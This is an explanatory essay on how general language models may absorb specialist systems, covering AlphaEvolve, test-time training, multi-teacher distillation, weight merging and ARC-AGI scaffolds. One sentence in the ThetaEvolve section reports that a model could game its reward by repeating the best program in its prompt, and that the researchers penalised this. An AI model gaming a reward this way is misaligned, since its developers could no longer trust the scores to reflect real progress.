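One of the problems is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The evaluator rejects arrangements with overlapping circles and returns this sum for the rest. The database favours high-scoring programs but also keeps a variety, so that the search explores more than one idea. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the model supplying the mutations and the evaluator measuring fitness.

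For many mathematical problems, the program that AlphaEvolve improves is itself a search. This program receives the best arrangement found so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to find a better one. AlphaEvolve can then replace programs that are good at making large early gains with others that are good at fine-tuning.

Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve's forerunner, FunSearch, in 2023 to make a discovery on an open scientific problem. FunSearch could change only one Python function of up to about 20 lines. It needed millions of samples from small language models, and larger models did not improve it. AlphaEvolve can edit hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of samples, and gets better as the underlying model improves, so more of its ability comes from that model, Gemini.

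Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. The results got worse when the researchers kept showing the model the same starting program instead of the latest ones, and also when they used only a small model.

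AlphaEvolve is only loosely a specialist system. It works in any field where software can score the answer, and it outperformed AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system built only for matrix multiplication. But its scaffold is designed for optimization, and someone has to write an evaluator for each new problem.

### Two routes back into Gemini

Google could improve Gemini by training it on the programs AlphaEvolve discovers, or by using those programs to make Gemini's training cheaper.

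Novikov and colleagues call it "a natural next step" to consider distilling AlphaEvolve's performance into the next generation of base models, which would be absorption. They expect this to improve the next AlphaEvolve as well, but report no attempt to do it. When AlphaEvolve became generally available on Google Cloud, the Google engineer Laurynas Tamulevičius described it as an agent "built on top of Gemini", which does not show whether Gemini has learned anything from AlphaEvolve. Unless Google documents such training, AlphaEvolve is not an established case of absorption.

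The other route is documented. Training Gemini involves multiplying very large matrices, which the software first cuts into blocks. The best block size depends on the shape of the matrices and on the chip. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing the block size that made these multiplications 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Another program AlphaEvolve found, which assigns jobs to machines, recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Google Cloud cites these gains when it promotes AlphaEvolve.

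A training run that would have taken 100 days now takes 99. The new rule changes how the software divides up the multiplication, but not what it calculates, so Gemini learns nothing from the faster run about choosing block sizes or packing circles. Google can use the saved day for more training, which might make Gemini slightly better at everything, including tasks AlphaEvolve has never attempted. Gemini therefore gains resources rather than skill, which cannot explain why a general model catches up with a specialist on a particular task. The two systems' records are still slightly dependent, because some of AlphaEvolve's success speeds up Gemini's development. Novikov and colleagues describe the gains so far as moderate, with months between rounds of improvement.

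### What a model can learn from a search

If a developer trained a model on everything AlphaEvolve produced while packing 26 circles, the model might memorize the best arrangement, or the program that produces it, and repeat it on request. This is answer learning, and it adds little because anyone with access to the answer can look it up.

The model might instead learn how to search this one problem, by learning which edits tend to improve circle-packing programs. A new search on the same problem would then progress faster with the trained weights than with the original ones.

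It would be more valuable for the model to learn how to improve programs in general, for instance by working out what limits a program and trying something the database doesn't already contain. Researchers would have to test for this by using the trained model on problems that were not in its training. Even a model that passed might still need the database and evaluator, so researchers would also have to test it without the search loop to show that a generalist had absorbed the whole system.

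### Learning to search one problem

In *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (2025), Surina, Mansouri and colleagues present EvoTune, which adds training to a search like FunSearch's. Periodically, EvoTune pairs higher-scoring programs with lower-scoring or broken ones and trains the model to make the better program in each pair more likely. Each round of training starts from the original weights and uses good programs from the whole search so far, which helps keep the model's proposals varied.

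The EvoTune experiments tested three small models, with 1 billion to 3.8 billion parameters, on three tasks: packing items into as few bins as possible, finding a short route through a set of cities (the travelling salesman problem), and fitting blocks onto a grid. The measure was how far the 50 best programs fell short of the optimum. After 22,400 programs, EvoTune's gap was smaller than the gap with frozen weights by 5–14% for the bins and 5–15% for the blocks, depending on the model, and by at most about 1% for the travelling salesman problem. Both methods sampled the same number of programs, but EvoTune also used computation for training, so the comparison favours it.

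The programs also did better on new sets of items, cities and blocks, which shows that they generalize. But this does not test the trained model on a new kind of task, so EvoTune's results are evidence only of learning to search one problem at a time.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) aim for that in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*. Their method, TTT-Discover, trains a model on a single problem while the model tries to solve it, and they say that the model need not generalize. They used gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, and trained a small set of added weights for 50 steps, with 512 attempts per step. A run costs about $500.

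Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward, but a discovery needs only one exceptional attempt. TTT-Discover therefore weights each attempt by

w = e^(βR) / average of e^(βR),

where R is the attempt's reward and β controls how strongly training favours the best ones. Attempts with w above 1 become more likely, and those below 1 less likely (leaving aside a penalty for moving too far from the original model). Suppose three attempts earn 0, 1.0 and 1.1. Measured against their average of 0.7, the two good attempts would get similar encouragement, +0.3 and +0.4. With β set to 10, their values of w − 1 are −0.19 and +1.19, so training encourages only the best attempt.

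TTT-Discover chooses which earlier solution to build on using a formula much like AlphaGo Zero's, but the formula uses the best result reached from each solution instead of the average. The table compares TTT-Discover with two methods that used the same model with frozen weights and the same number of attempts. One is OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, and the other makes 25,600 independent attempts and keeps the best. The first two columns are bounds on mathematical constants, and the third is the running time of a kernel, a low-level program for a graphics processor. Lower is better in all three.

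| Method | Erdős minimum overlap | First autocorrelation inequality | Kernel on an H100 chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human result | 0.380927 | 1.50973 | 1,371 µs |
| AlphaEvolve, best reported | 0.380924 | 1.50317 | – |
| OpenEvolve, frozen weights | 0.380965 | 1.50719 | – |
| 25,600 independent attempts, frozen weights | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 5,390 µs |
| TTT-Discover | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 1,161 µs |

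The difference is largest for the kernel. The best kernel from the frozen model's independent attempts took almost four times as long to run as the best human entry, while TTT-Discover's took 15% less time than that entry. But independent attempts cannot build on one another, so some of this gain may come from reusing earlier solutions rather than from training. OpenEvolve does reuse them, but its long prompts often left the model without enough room to finish its answer, so neither comparison isolates the effect of changing the weights.

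On the Erdős problem, the independent attempts beat AlphaEvolve without any training. TTT-Discover did not beat AlphaEvolve's record on a second autocorrelation inequality or the best human entry on another kernel task.

The training rewarded speed only on H100 chips, yet the resulting kernel was also the fastest on three other chip types. As with EvoTune, the program itself carried over to new conditions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues treat the trained model as a means of finding a solution, so they could discard the new weights once they had it. A developer could add the solution to a general model's training data, but that alone might teach the model only the answer.

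### Learning that carries over to other problems

In *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) separate the problems used for training from those used for testing. They work on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Their system, SOAR, has an open-weight model write 3,000 Python programs for a puzzle and then make 3,000 attempts to refine them. SOAR chooses the final answer by a vote among the programs' outputs, giving more weight to programs that get more of the examples right.

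Most searches fail, which would leave few correct programs to train on. SOAR gets more training data by turning failed programs into solutions to new puzzles. Suppose a puzzle's rule is to reflect a grid, but the model writes a program that rotates it. That program correctly solves a different puzzle, whose outputs are the rotated grids. SOAR runs the program to produce those outputs and trains the model on the new puzzle and its solution. It also trains the model on its successful repairs of faulty programs.

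With the models' weights frozen, the search solved 14–26% of the test puzzles, depending on the model, while the models alone solved 1–2%. Four rounds of training on a separate set of 400 puzzles added 10–19 percentage points. Further training on the test puzzles, without their answers, added 3–5 points, and the best final score was 52%.

The first of these gains cannot come from answer learning, because each test puzzle has its own rule. The models had learned something about solving ARC puzzles that applied to new ones, but all the puzzles share a format and many basic ideas, so the models learned to search one family of problems. The gains also depend on generating 6,000 programs per puzzle. SOAR trains its models to write programs from scratch as well as to refine them, so their single attempts probably improved too, but these scores do not measure that.

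Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) tested transfer between different problems with *ThetaEvolve*, which runs a simplified AlphaEvolve loop and uses the evaluator's scores as rewards for reinforcement learning. The model could earn a high reward by repeating the best program in its prompt, so ThetaEvolve penalizes any program equivalent to one already in the database. This rules out the simplest kind of answer learning.

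Wang and colleagues used models with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters on circle packing and other mathematical optimization problems. After 200 steps, the smaller model's average circle-packing score was 2.35 with training and 2.03 with frozen weights. The frozen model reached only 2.10 after 600 steps. The larger model scored almost 2.636 either way, and even its frozen version beat AlphaEvolve's packing, so that record did not depend on training. Wang and colleagues say that training consistently beat frozen search, but on a problem about matrices, the small frozen model had a slightly higher average score after three times as many steps, although its best score was lower.

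Wang and colleagues then froze the small model's weights from partway through its best circle-packing run and used them to start a new search. The results improved faster than with the original model and reached a better score, so training had improved the model's ability to search for solutions to that problem. They also tested the same weights on problems the model had not been trained on. Its average results were significantly better than the original model's, and often as good as those of models trained on the new problems, but its best results were only slightly better.

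Of these experiments, this one gives the strongest evidence that a model can learn to search in general, but it used only one small model and a handful of similar problems. The model may also have learned to write edits that the scaffold can apply, which would help on any problem. Wang and colleagues checked this by training a model with a reward only for correct format, and it did no better than the frozen model. This makes better formatting a less likely explanation, but they tested that model on the problem it was trained on, not on new ones.

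### Taking the loop away

In the transfer test, the model still had the program database and the evaluator. Wang and colleagues also tried training without the database, starting the model from the same initial program each time. This version did much worse than ThetaEvolve, and worse even than frozen search with the database. They argue that a model has almost no chance of writing an advanced program in one step, so it rarely earns a reward it can learn from. The database breaks the task into small improvements that the model can sometimes make.

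A trained model might not always need the database, because a reasoning model could in principle record its attempts in its chain of thought. But AlphaEvolve makes thousands of attempts, some of which take hours to evaluate, and the programs would still have to run outside the model.

Researchers are also still improving the scaffold. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source evolutionary search that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) builds on OpenEvolve to look for grids of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible while avoiding certain patterns. The paper cites the recent success of AlphaEvolve-style search in finding complex mathematical constructions as its reason for using the method.

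In all four experiments, the researchers trained a language model to improve at a narrow set of tasks, which is closer to creating a specialist than to improving a generalist. Wang and colleagues suggest training one model on many optimization problems at once, and perhaps making this part of a general model's later training. A developer could then show absorption by training the model with and without the search data and testing both versions on new problems without the search loop.

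## Open-weight models: specialists trained in order to be merged

In the program-search experiments, researchers trained a model for narrow tasks and did not go on to improve a general one. Some developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, now do both. They copy one base model several times, train each copy in a different domain, and then train a single model to do what all the copies can do. They create the specialists only for this purpose, and users receive the final model. Several of these companies publish their methods, so this transfer is much better documented than any inside Gemini or OpenAI's models.

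Training that improves one skill can make others worse. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, calls this the see-saw effect in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), and splitting the work among specialists avoids it. Domains also need different rewards, because software can check a program or a mathematical answer, but an essay needs a judge with a list of criteria.

### Training on the specialists' answers

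DeepSeek used specialists in this way for V3.2, which it released in December 2025. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists six specialized domains: mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agentic tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. (In an agentic task, the model takes a series of actions with tools.) DeepSeek trained each specialist from the same base model, using a large amount of reinforcement learning in that specialist's domain. It then trained the final model on the specialists' answers to problems in their domains.

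According to DeepSeek, models trained on the specialists' answers performed only marginally worse than the specialists themselves, and further reinforcement learning effectively closed the gap. This last stage of V3.2's training ran for thousands of steps. It mixed reasoning, agentic tasks and human preferences, because a model trained on one kind of task after another can forget the earlier ones.

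This is absorption of outputs, as when DeepSeek reused DeepSeekMath-V2's data to train V3.2-Speciale. But DeepSeek built these six specialists as a step in making the generalist.

### More than ten teachers for one student

DeepSeek kept the specialists for its next model but changed how it combined them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores text the student model writes, entirely replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers, including separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, which it produced by varying the penalty for long answers. The larger V4 model trained this way has 1.6 trillion parameters.

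Training reduces the quantity

L = w₁ D(student ‖ teacher₁) + w₂ D(student ‖ teacher₂) + … + w_N D(student ‖ teacher_N),

where N is the number of teachers, and each w is the importance DeepSeek gives to a teacher. D, the divergence that on-policy distillation reduces, is usually called the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, "reverse" because it averages over the student's text rather than the teacher's. The mathematics teacher guides the student on mathematics problems, the coding teacher on programming, and so on.

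Suppose the student is solving an equation and has three possible next words:

| Next word | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | log(teacher ÷ student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| add | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.92 |
| factor | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.85 |
| guess | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.69 |

The last column is the per-token signal, which is positive for words to which the teacher gives a higher probability than the student does, and negative for the others. The divergence at this position is the negative of the signal's average, weighted by the student's probabilities: 0.5 × 0.92 − 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.69, or about 0.34.

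This signal takes the least compute to use when the teacher scores only the word the student wrote. If the student wrote "add", the signal is −0.92, and training makes "add" less likely. But the signal doesn't show which word would have been better. With a step size of 1, the update lowers the raw score for "add" by 0.46 and raises the scores for "factor" by 0.27 and "guess" by 0.18, even though the student already gives "guess" a higher probability than the teacher does.

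These errors cancel out over many samples. On average, the update lowers "add" by 0.29, raises "factor" by 0.36 and lowers "guess" by 0.07. One step of this size would change the student's probabilities to about 0.38, 0.43 and 0.19, and the divergence would fall from 0.34 to 0.15. A developer can calculate this average update directly by comparing the teacher's and student's probabilities for every word.

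DeepSeek chose the direct calculation for V4 because the single-token estimate varies widely and often makes training unstable. The vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so storing every teacher's probabilities would take too much memory. DeepSeek instead stores each teacher's last internal state and recalculates the probabilities when it needs them.

Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, using a model that handles text and images. After 50 updates, feedback on single tokens had raised the average score by 0.5 points. Comparing the whole vocabulary, or only the student's 16 or 128 most likely tokens, had raised it by 1.7 to 2.0 points. A developer can therefore get most of the benefit without comparing the whole vocabulary.

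### Why the student writes the text

A student that imitates fixed answers is trained only on text its teacher wrote. If it has a 0.1% chance at each token of writing something the teacher never would, the chance that it does so at least once in a 2,000-token answer is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. The student must then continue from text unlike anything in its training, which makes further mistakes more likely. *REGEN* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how these errors build up over a long answer.

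In on-policy distillation, a student model that makes an algebra mistake can learn to correct it, because a good teacher model will give a high probability to words that begin a correction. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) relates this to DAgger, a 2011 method in which an expert advises a learner on the situations that result from the learner's own actions.

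One drawback of the approach is that the student must keep writing new answers throughout training. Zhang also points out that the teacher's feedback may be less reliable on text it might never have written itself. Chang and colleagues nevertheless got better results with this approach. Their student's score rose from 67.6 to 68.6 when it trained on the teachers' fixed answers, and to 69.8 when it trained on its own.

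### Gains and losses in MiMo-V2-Flash

Xiaomi published before-and-after scores for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters, in January 2026. It first trained a general student on examples, then trained specialists for search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety. The student then learned from them by on-policy distillation, with the signal

log(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability) + α × outcome.

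The outcome term is positive when an answer earns a higher reward than the student's other attempts at the same problem, and α sets the term's weight. The table compares the student before and after this stage with the best teacher on each test.

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
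| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Tau2-Bench (conversations that require tools) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| BrowseComp (finding information on the web) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 (the student itself) | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (the student itself) | 86.2 |

The student caught up with its teachers on mathematics and programming problems. It gained 5.6 of the 6.4 points that separated it from the best teacher on SWE-bench Verified, but only 2.9 of 9.2 on BrowseComp. Xiaomi's claim that students "perfectly master teacher expertise" is therefore too strong.

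The BrowseComp result may be due to how Xiaomi trained that teacher. The best teachers for mathematics, coding and tool use came from reinforcement learning, but the best one for BrowseComp came from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. Fine-tuning may have moved this teacher further from the student, making its feedback harder to use. The scores alone are not enough to test this explanation.

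The loss in creative writing needs a different explanation, because no specialist was better at it than the student was before training. Training in other domains probably changed weights that the student also used for writing. Such side effects can also improve scores. On the hard prompts, where again no specialist was better than the student, the student's score rose by 4.1 points.

These scores come close to the ablation that would best demonstrate absorption, because they show one large model before and after it learned from specialists. But the outcome term also let the student learn from its own successes, so some of the gain may not come from the teachers. The "before" scores also reflect specialists' influence, because Xiaomi first trained the student on examples written by specialized models.

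Xiaomi also proposes repeating the process by putting the improved student through specialist training again to produce stronger teachers for the next student. This resembles expert iteration, with reinforcement learning in a single domain in place of AlphaGo Zero's search. As in the board games, each round can help only if the teachers become better than the student. Xiaomi lists the cycle among the method's advantages, but that is weaker evidence than a measured gain from several rounds.

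Other developers have adopted the method. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 250-billion-parameter model from the Korean company Upstage, which trained twelve specialists and merged them this way. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with seven specialist teachers. Its developers used only the single-token signal, without the reward for a successful outcome. Zhang's survey also cites Qwen3 and GLM-5 as models trained with on-policy distillation. Uses of the technique include passing skills from a stronger model to a weaker one and keeping a model from losing skills between training stages.

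### When several teachers are no better than one

Large companies have adopted the method, which shows that it is practical but not that it is the best way to combine specialists. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Teacher Assignment*, tested the method on Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion, 4 billion and 2 billion parameters. At each size, they trained specialists in mathematics, programming and following instructions, then used them to teach a student model of the same size. The scores below are averages over six tests, two in each domain.

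| Method | 9 billion | 4 billion | 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 57.1 | 47.7 | 24.0 |
| Distillation from the best single teacher | 58.5 | 50.9 | 28.8 |
| Distillation from all three teachers | 58.4 | 50.3 | 26.6 |
| The same, with rescaled feedback | 59.6 | 52.5 | 29.0 |
| Adding together the specialists' weight changes | 60.5 | 53.2 | 32.7 |
| Imitating the specialists' fixed answers | 62.6 | 55.9 | 32.9 |

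The student with three teachers never beat the student with the best single teacher, and its main weakness was mathematics. At 9 billion parameters, a student taught only by the mathematics specialist averaged 64.2 on the two mathematics tests, close to the specialist's 64.6. The student with all three teachers averaged 59.3, slightly below its starting score.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the size of the feedback. The instruction-following teacher's signals varied far more than the mathematics teacher's, so they had more influence on the shared weights. In the 4-billion-parameter student, instruction following initially accounted for 94% of the combined gradient, which determines how training changes the weights. Giving each domain the same number of problems did not correct this imbalance.

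Their remedy multiplies each domain's feedback by

(spread of all the feedback) ÷ (spread of that domain's feedback),

with the multiplier kept between 0.25 and 4. Spread here means standard deviation. If the overall spread is 1 and the spread for mathematics is 0.5, mathematics feedback counts twice as much as before. The instruction-following multiplier was at the minimum of 0.25 in most batches. This rescaling recovered most of the lost gain in mathematics. Turning down the instruction-following feedback helped more than turning up mathematics alone, and fixed weights of 2 for mathematics, 1 for programming and 0.25 for instruction following worked about as well at the two larger sizes.

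Even after this correction, the method scored lower than the two simpler ones at the bottom of the table. The comparison with imitation is not entirely fair, because the imitating students trained on answers of up to about 16,000 tokens, while the others wrote answers of at most about 8,000 during training. The amount of computation also differed. These models are all far smaller than DeepSeek-V4 or MiMo-V2-Flash, so the ranking may not hold for the largest models.

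### Merging weights directly

Specialists with a common base have the same set of weights in the same arrangement, which makes it possible to combine them without any further training. The simplest method is to average their changes:

merged weights = base weights + average of (specialist's weights − base weights).

Chang and colleagues used a variant of this on five specialists made from Qwen3-VL, a 30-billion-parameter model, in science and mathematics, questions about images, reading documents, locating items on a computer screen, and reasoning about physical spaces. The base model averaged 58.1. A hypothetical model that matched the best specialist in every domain would have scored 70.9.

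The merged model scored 67.6, closing 74% of that gap without additional training. The base model needed 200 updates of on-policy distillation to reach almost the same score. When Chang and colleagues started distillation from the merged model instead, 50 updates raised its score to 69.8, closing 92% of the gap.

But some of these specialists were not very specialized. On its own, the document specialist averaged 68.4 across all five domains, slightly above the merged model, because its developers had trained it in several domains before concentrating on documents. Chang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with four narrower specialists. After 100 updates, the student that started from a merged model scored 1.4 points higher than the one that started from the strongest specialist.

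Results with text models are mixed. Chang and colleagues cite a study by Xie and colleagues in which well-tuned distillation from fixed answers matched the multi-teacher method, while merging weights recovered most of the gain. In another study they cite, a simple average closed less than half the gap between the student and its teachers.

*Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that specialists with a common base may not need this training stage. Its method calculates the merged weights one layer at a time, keeping each layer's output as close as possible to each specialist's output on that specialist's own answers. Suppose a layer has a single weight, equal to 2 in one specialist and 4 in another, and the average squared input is 9 in the first and 1 in the second. The best merged weight is (2 × 9 + 4 × 1) ÷ (9 + 1), or 2.2, which is closer to the first specialist's weight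 because adjusting that weight would change its output more.

The calculation requires running each specialist on only a few hundred of its own answers. The merged model was nearly as accurate as each specialist in that specialist's own area, and more accurate on average than either. Training is still necessary when the student and teachers differ in size or design, because their weights then don't correspond one to one.

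Chen and colleagues offer another alternative to having the teachers score new text. They train the generalist on answers the specialists wrote during their own reinforcement learning, including the failures, which developers usually throw away. Training makes the generalist more likely to produce the successful answers and less likely to produce the failed ones, but a failed answer counts for less if the generalist would rarely have written it. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they report that the method matched multi-teacher distillation with much less compute.

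### Specialists that have drifted from their base

The cheaper methods may depend on specialists staying close to the model they came from. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, studied six specialists that had gone through extensive fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning. These had moved further from the base, a 35-billion-parameter model that the Chinese video company Kuaishou had adapted for its own use. Liang and colleagues measured success by

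recovery = (merged score − base score) ÷ (specialists' score − base score),

using averages over the six domains. A recovery of 100% means that the merged model matched the specialists on average.

| Method | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Distillation from fixed answers, best version | 24.2% |
| Plain multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 30.0% |
| Merging weights, best version | 42.3% |
| Strongest earlier multi-teacher method | 79.8% |
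| Liang and colleagues' full method | 97.0% |

Plain on-policy distillation lowered the score from 72.9 to 69.3 on business tasks that require tools. Liang and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to low overlap between the student's and teacher's most likely tokens. If the student almost never generates the teacher's most likely token, single-token feedback mostly discourages bad choices without reinforcing the better one.

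Their method starts by averaging the weights of the base model and all six specialists, which increases the overlap. In general reasoning, for instance, the student and teacher shared 68.8% of their 32 most likely tokens before merging and 75.3% after. The researchers then trained the student on problems that a specialist could solve but the base model could not, giving each teacher equal influence. They used a frozen copy of the merged model as an extra teacher to help preserve existing skills. A short final stage focused on the domains that still lagged.

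The difference between 30% and 97% is smaller than it looks, because the specialists' average was only 3.6 points above the base model's. Many of the tests were also internal to the company, so outsiders cannot repeat them. Liang and colleagues recovered 97.5% in an open experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model, but the strongest earlier method recovered 94.1% in the same experiment.

These studies therefore disagree mostly about which method to use, and the answer seems to depend on how far the specialists have drifted. In each study, some method transferred much of the specialists' skill to a single model.

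### Copies of a model, not search systems

The specialists in these pipelines are much easier to merge than a system such as AlphaProof. Each is an ordinary language model, usually the same size and design as the student, and its skill is already in its weights. It has no tree search for a developer to remove and no hand-written strategy for selecting among thousands of answers.

Some of these specialists do train inside a scaffold. Xiaomi's coding specialist, for example, could run commands, edit text and declare that it had finished. Xiaomi kept the instructions minimal and prescribed no workflow, so that the model would discover good practices for itself. But the tools still run outside the student, so these pipelines show that a general model can absorb skills that developers first trained separately, not that it can absorb a scaffold.

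On-policy distillation would also be hard to apply to a search system, because the teacher must give a probability for each token the student writes. A language model calculates these probabilities whenever it reads a text. AlphaGo Zero got similar probabilities for its moves by searching before each one, but searching at every token of a long answer would take a great deal of compute. DeepSeek had also already struggled with tree search over text when it trained R1.

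A developer could instead train the model to imitate the answers a scaffold selected, much as DeepSeek did with V3.2's specialists. This is less promising for programs that AlphaEvolve reached through a long series of edits, because the model might almost never write one in a single attempt.

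## ARC puzzles and software agents: scaffolds that move into the product

A developer can take over a scaffold's work without training a model to imitate it, by running a similar program on its own servers and selling the program and model together as a single model. The ARC-AGI benchmarks are useful for observing this because their organizers publish scores and costs both for models on their own and for scaffolds that outsiders build around them.

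The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills rather than how much it knows. As in the SOAR experiments, the solver must infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new one. In one puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, the harder second edition, each grid contains shapes that a person might see as spaceships with coloured particles at the exhaust end. The solver must move the particles to the nose, extending the ship in its direction of travel. Official scores come from 120 unpublished tasks, and solvers get two guesses for each test grid.

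### Twenty-nine attempts and three judges

On 3 February 2026, a system built by independent researcher Johan Land took the highest verified score on ARC-AGI-2, 72.9%. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a scaffold around three general models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

The scaffold collects up to 29 independent attempts at each puzzle. In eight, a model reads the grids as text, in ten it sees a picture of them, and in eleven it writes a program that transforms one grid into the other. GPT-5.2 makes 21 of the 29 attempts. If the early attempts agree, the scaffold skips the later, more expensive ones.

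On the hardest puzzles, the models often make the same mistake, so the most common answer is often wrong. Land therefore uses three copies of GPT-5.2 as judges. Each reads every attempt, including its reasoning, in a single prompt of 30,000 to 80,000 tokens, and picks the two answers it rates most likely to be correct. A judge can also combine parts of several attempts into a new answer. A first choice gets two points and a second choice gets one. If the judges choose A then B, A then C, and C then A, A gets five points, C three and B one, so the scaffold submits A and C. On the 167 test grids in the public tasks, the judges solved seven more than a majority vote would have. They accounted for 13% of the system's cost.

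Land kept the prompts short. Giving the models templates for how to reason, or asking them to refine earlier attempts, made their attempts more alike and lowered the score. The system therefore relies mainly on more attempts and better selection, with little advice about how to solve ARC puzzles. It is still a specialist scaffold, because Land tuned the mix of text, pictures and programs on ARC's public tasks.

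### How general models passed it

Nine days after Land's result, Google reported 84.6% for a new version of Gemini 3 Deep Think. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.5%. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* calls the cost per task negligible.

The table shows costs for some of the other systems, using figures from Land, ARC Prize (2025) and *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Poetiq is a start-up that builds scaffolds around other companies' models.

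| Model | Outside scaffold | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | None | 31.1% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Poetiq's | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2, highest effort | None | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, high effort | None | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Opus 4.5 | Land's | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high effort | None | 69.2% | $3.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | None | 77.1% | $0.96 |

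Land's system cost about 20 times as much per task as GPT-5.2 alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then scored higher at about a fortieth of the cost of Land's system. The official cost probably makes Land's method look worse than it is, since the same system cost $19.69 per task on the public set. Land suspects that failed requests to OpenAI inflated the official bill. The privacy settings for the official test also disabled tool calls, so the models could not run and correct their programs as they wrote them.

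Nine days is too short for Google to have studied Land's system, produced training data, trained a large model on it and tested the result. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, had needed 50 days to get from Land's submission to an official score. Deep Think's training must have been complete, or nearly complete, when Land's score came out. Google could have learned from earlier scaffolds, such as the one Poetiq had already published for Gemini 3 Pro, but there is no public evidence that it did. Google also had its own form of search. Deep Think had been exploring solutions in parallel since at least the 2025 mathematical olympiad.

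The nine-day gap partly reflects when the results were published. Land submitted the system on 15 December, 59 days before Google's announcement. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that by late December Poetiq's scaffold, using GPT-5.2, had reached 75% on the public tasks for under $8 per task. Land's system scored 76.1% on the same tasks. Measured from these dates, the general models took about two months to catch up.

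GPT-5.6 Sol came out five months after Land's result, so the time objection does not apply to it. Land has released the code and more than 7 million lines of prompts, reasoning and judges' comments, which a developer could use as training data. But OpenAI has not said it used them, so this case also counts as replacement.

General models may have gained more from training on the puzzles themselves. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think in 2025, the model's reasoning referred to ARC's colours by name, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. ARC Prize concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training and was probably helping models solve the puzzles, though it could not tell how much. The official tasks remain unpublished, so the models cannot simply have memorized the answers. But a score is weaker evidence of a general ability to learn new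 skills if the model was trained on similar puzzles.

Land expects the advantage of any fixed scaffold over its best single model to shrink as models improve. In 2025, ARC Prize predicted more specifically that general-purpose improvements to scaffolds would move "behind the API", into the model developer's own service. It expected the best scores on particular tasks to keep coming from outside scaffolds with specialized knowledge and checkers.

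### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with simple turn-based games on a grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. Scoring compares the number of actions the AI takes on each level with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)².

If the baseline for a level is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 therefore scores 25% for that level. A cap limits the credit for beating the baseline, and later levels count for more.

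GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, which puzzled its developers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

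OpenAI changed both features. Its version of the harness kept the model's reasoning from one turn to the next and replaced truncation with compaction, which summarizes a long conversation so that it can continue. On the 25 public games, these changes raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it generated to about a sixth. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than the official score, but the changes contained no advice about the games. OpenAI also uses the same settings in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex.

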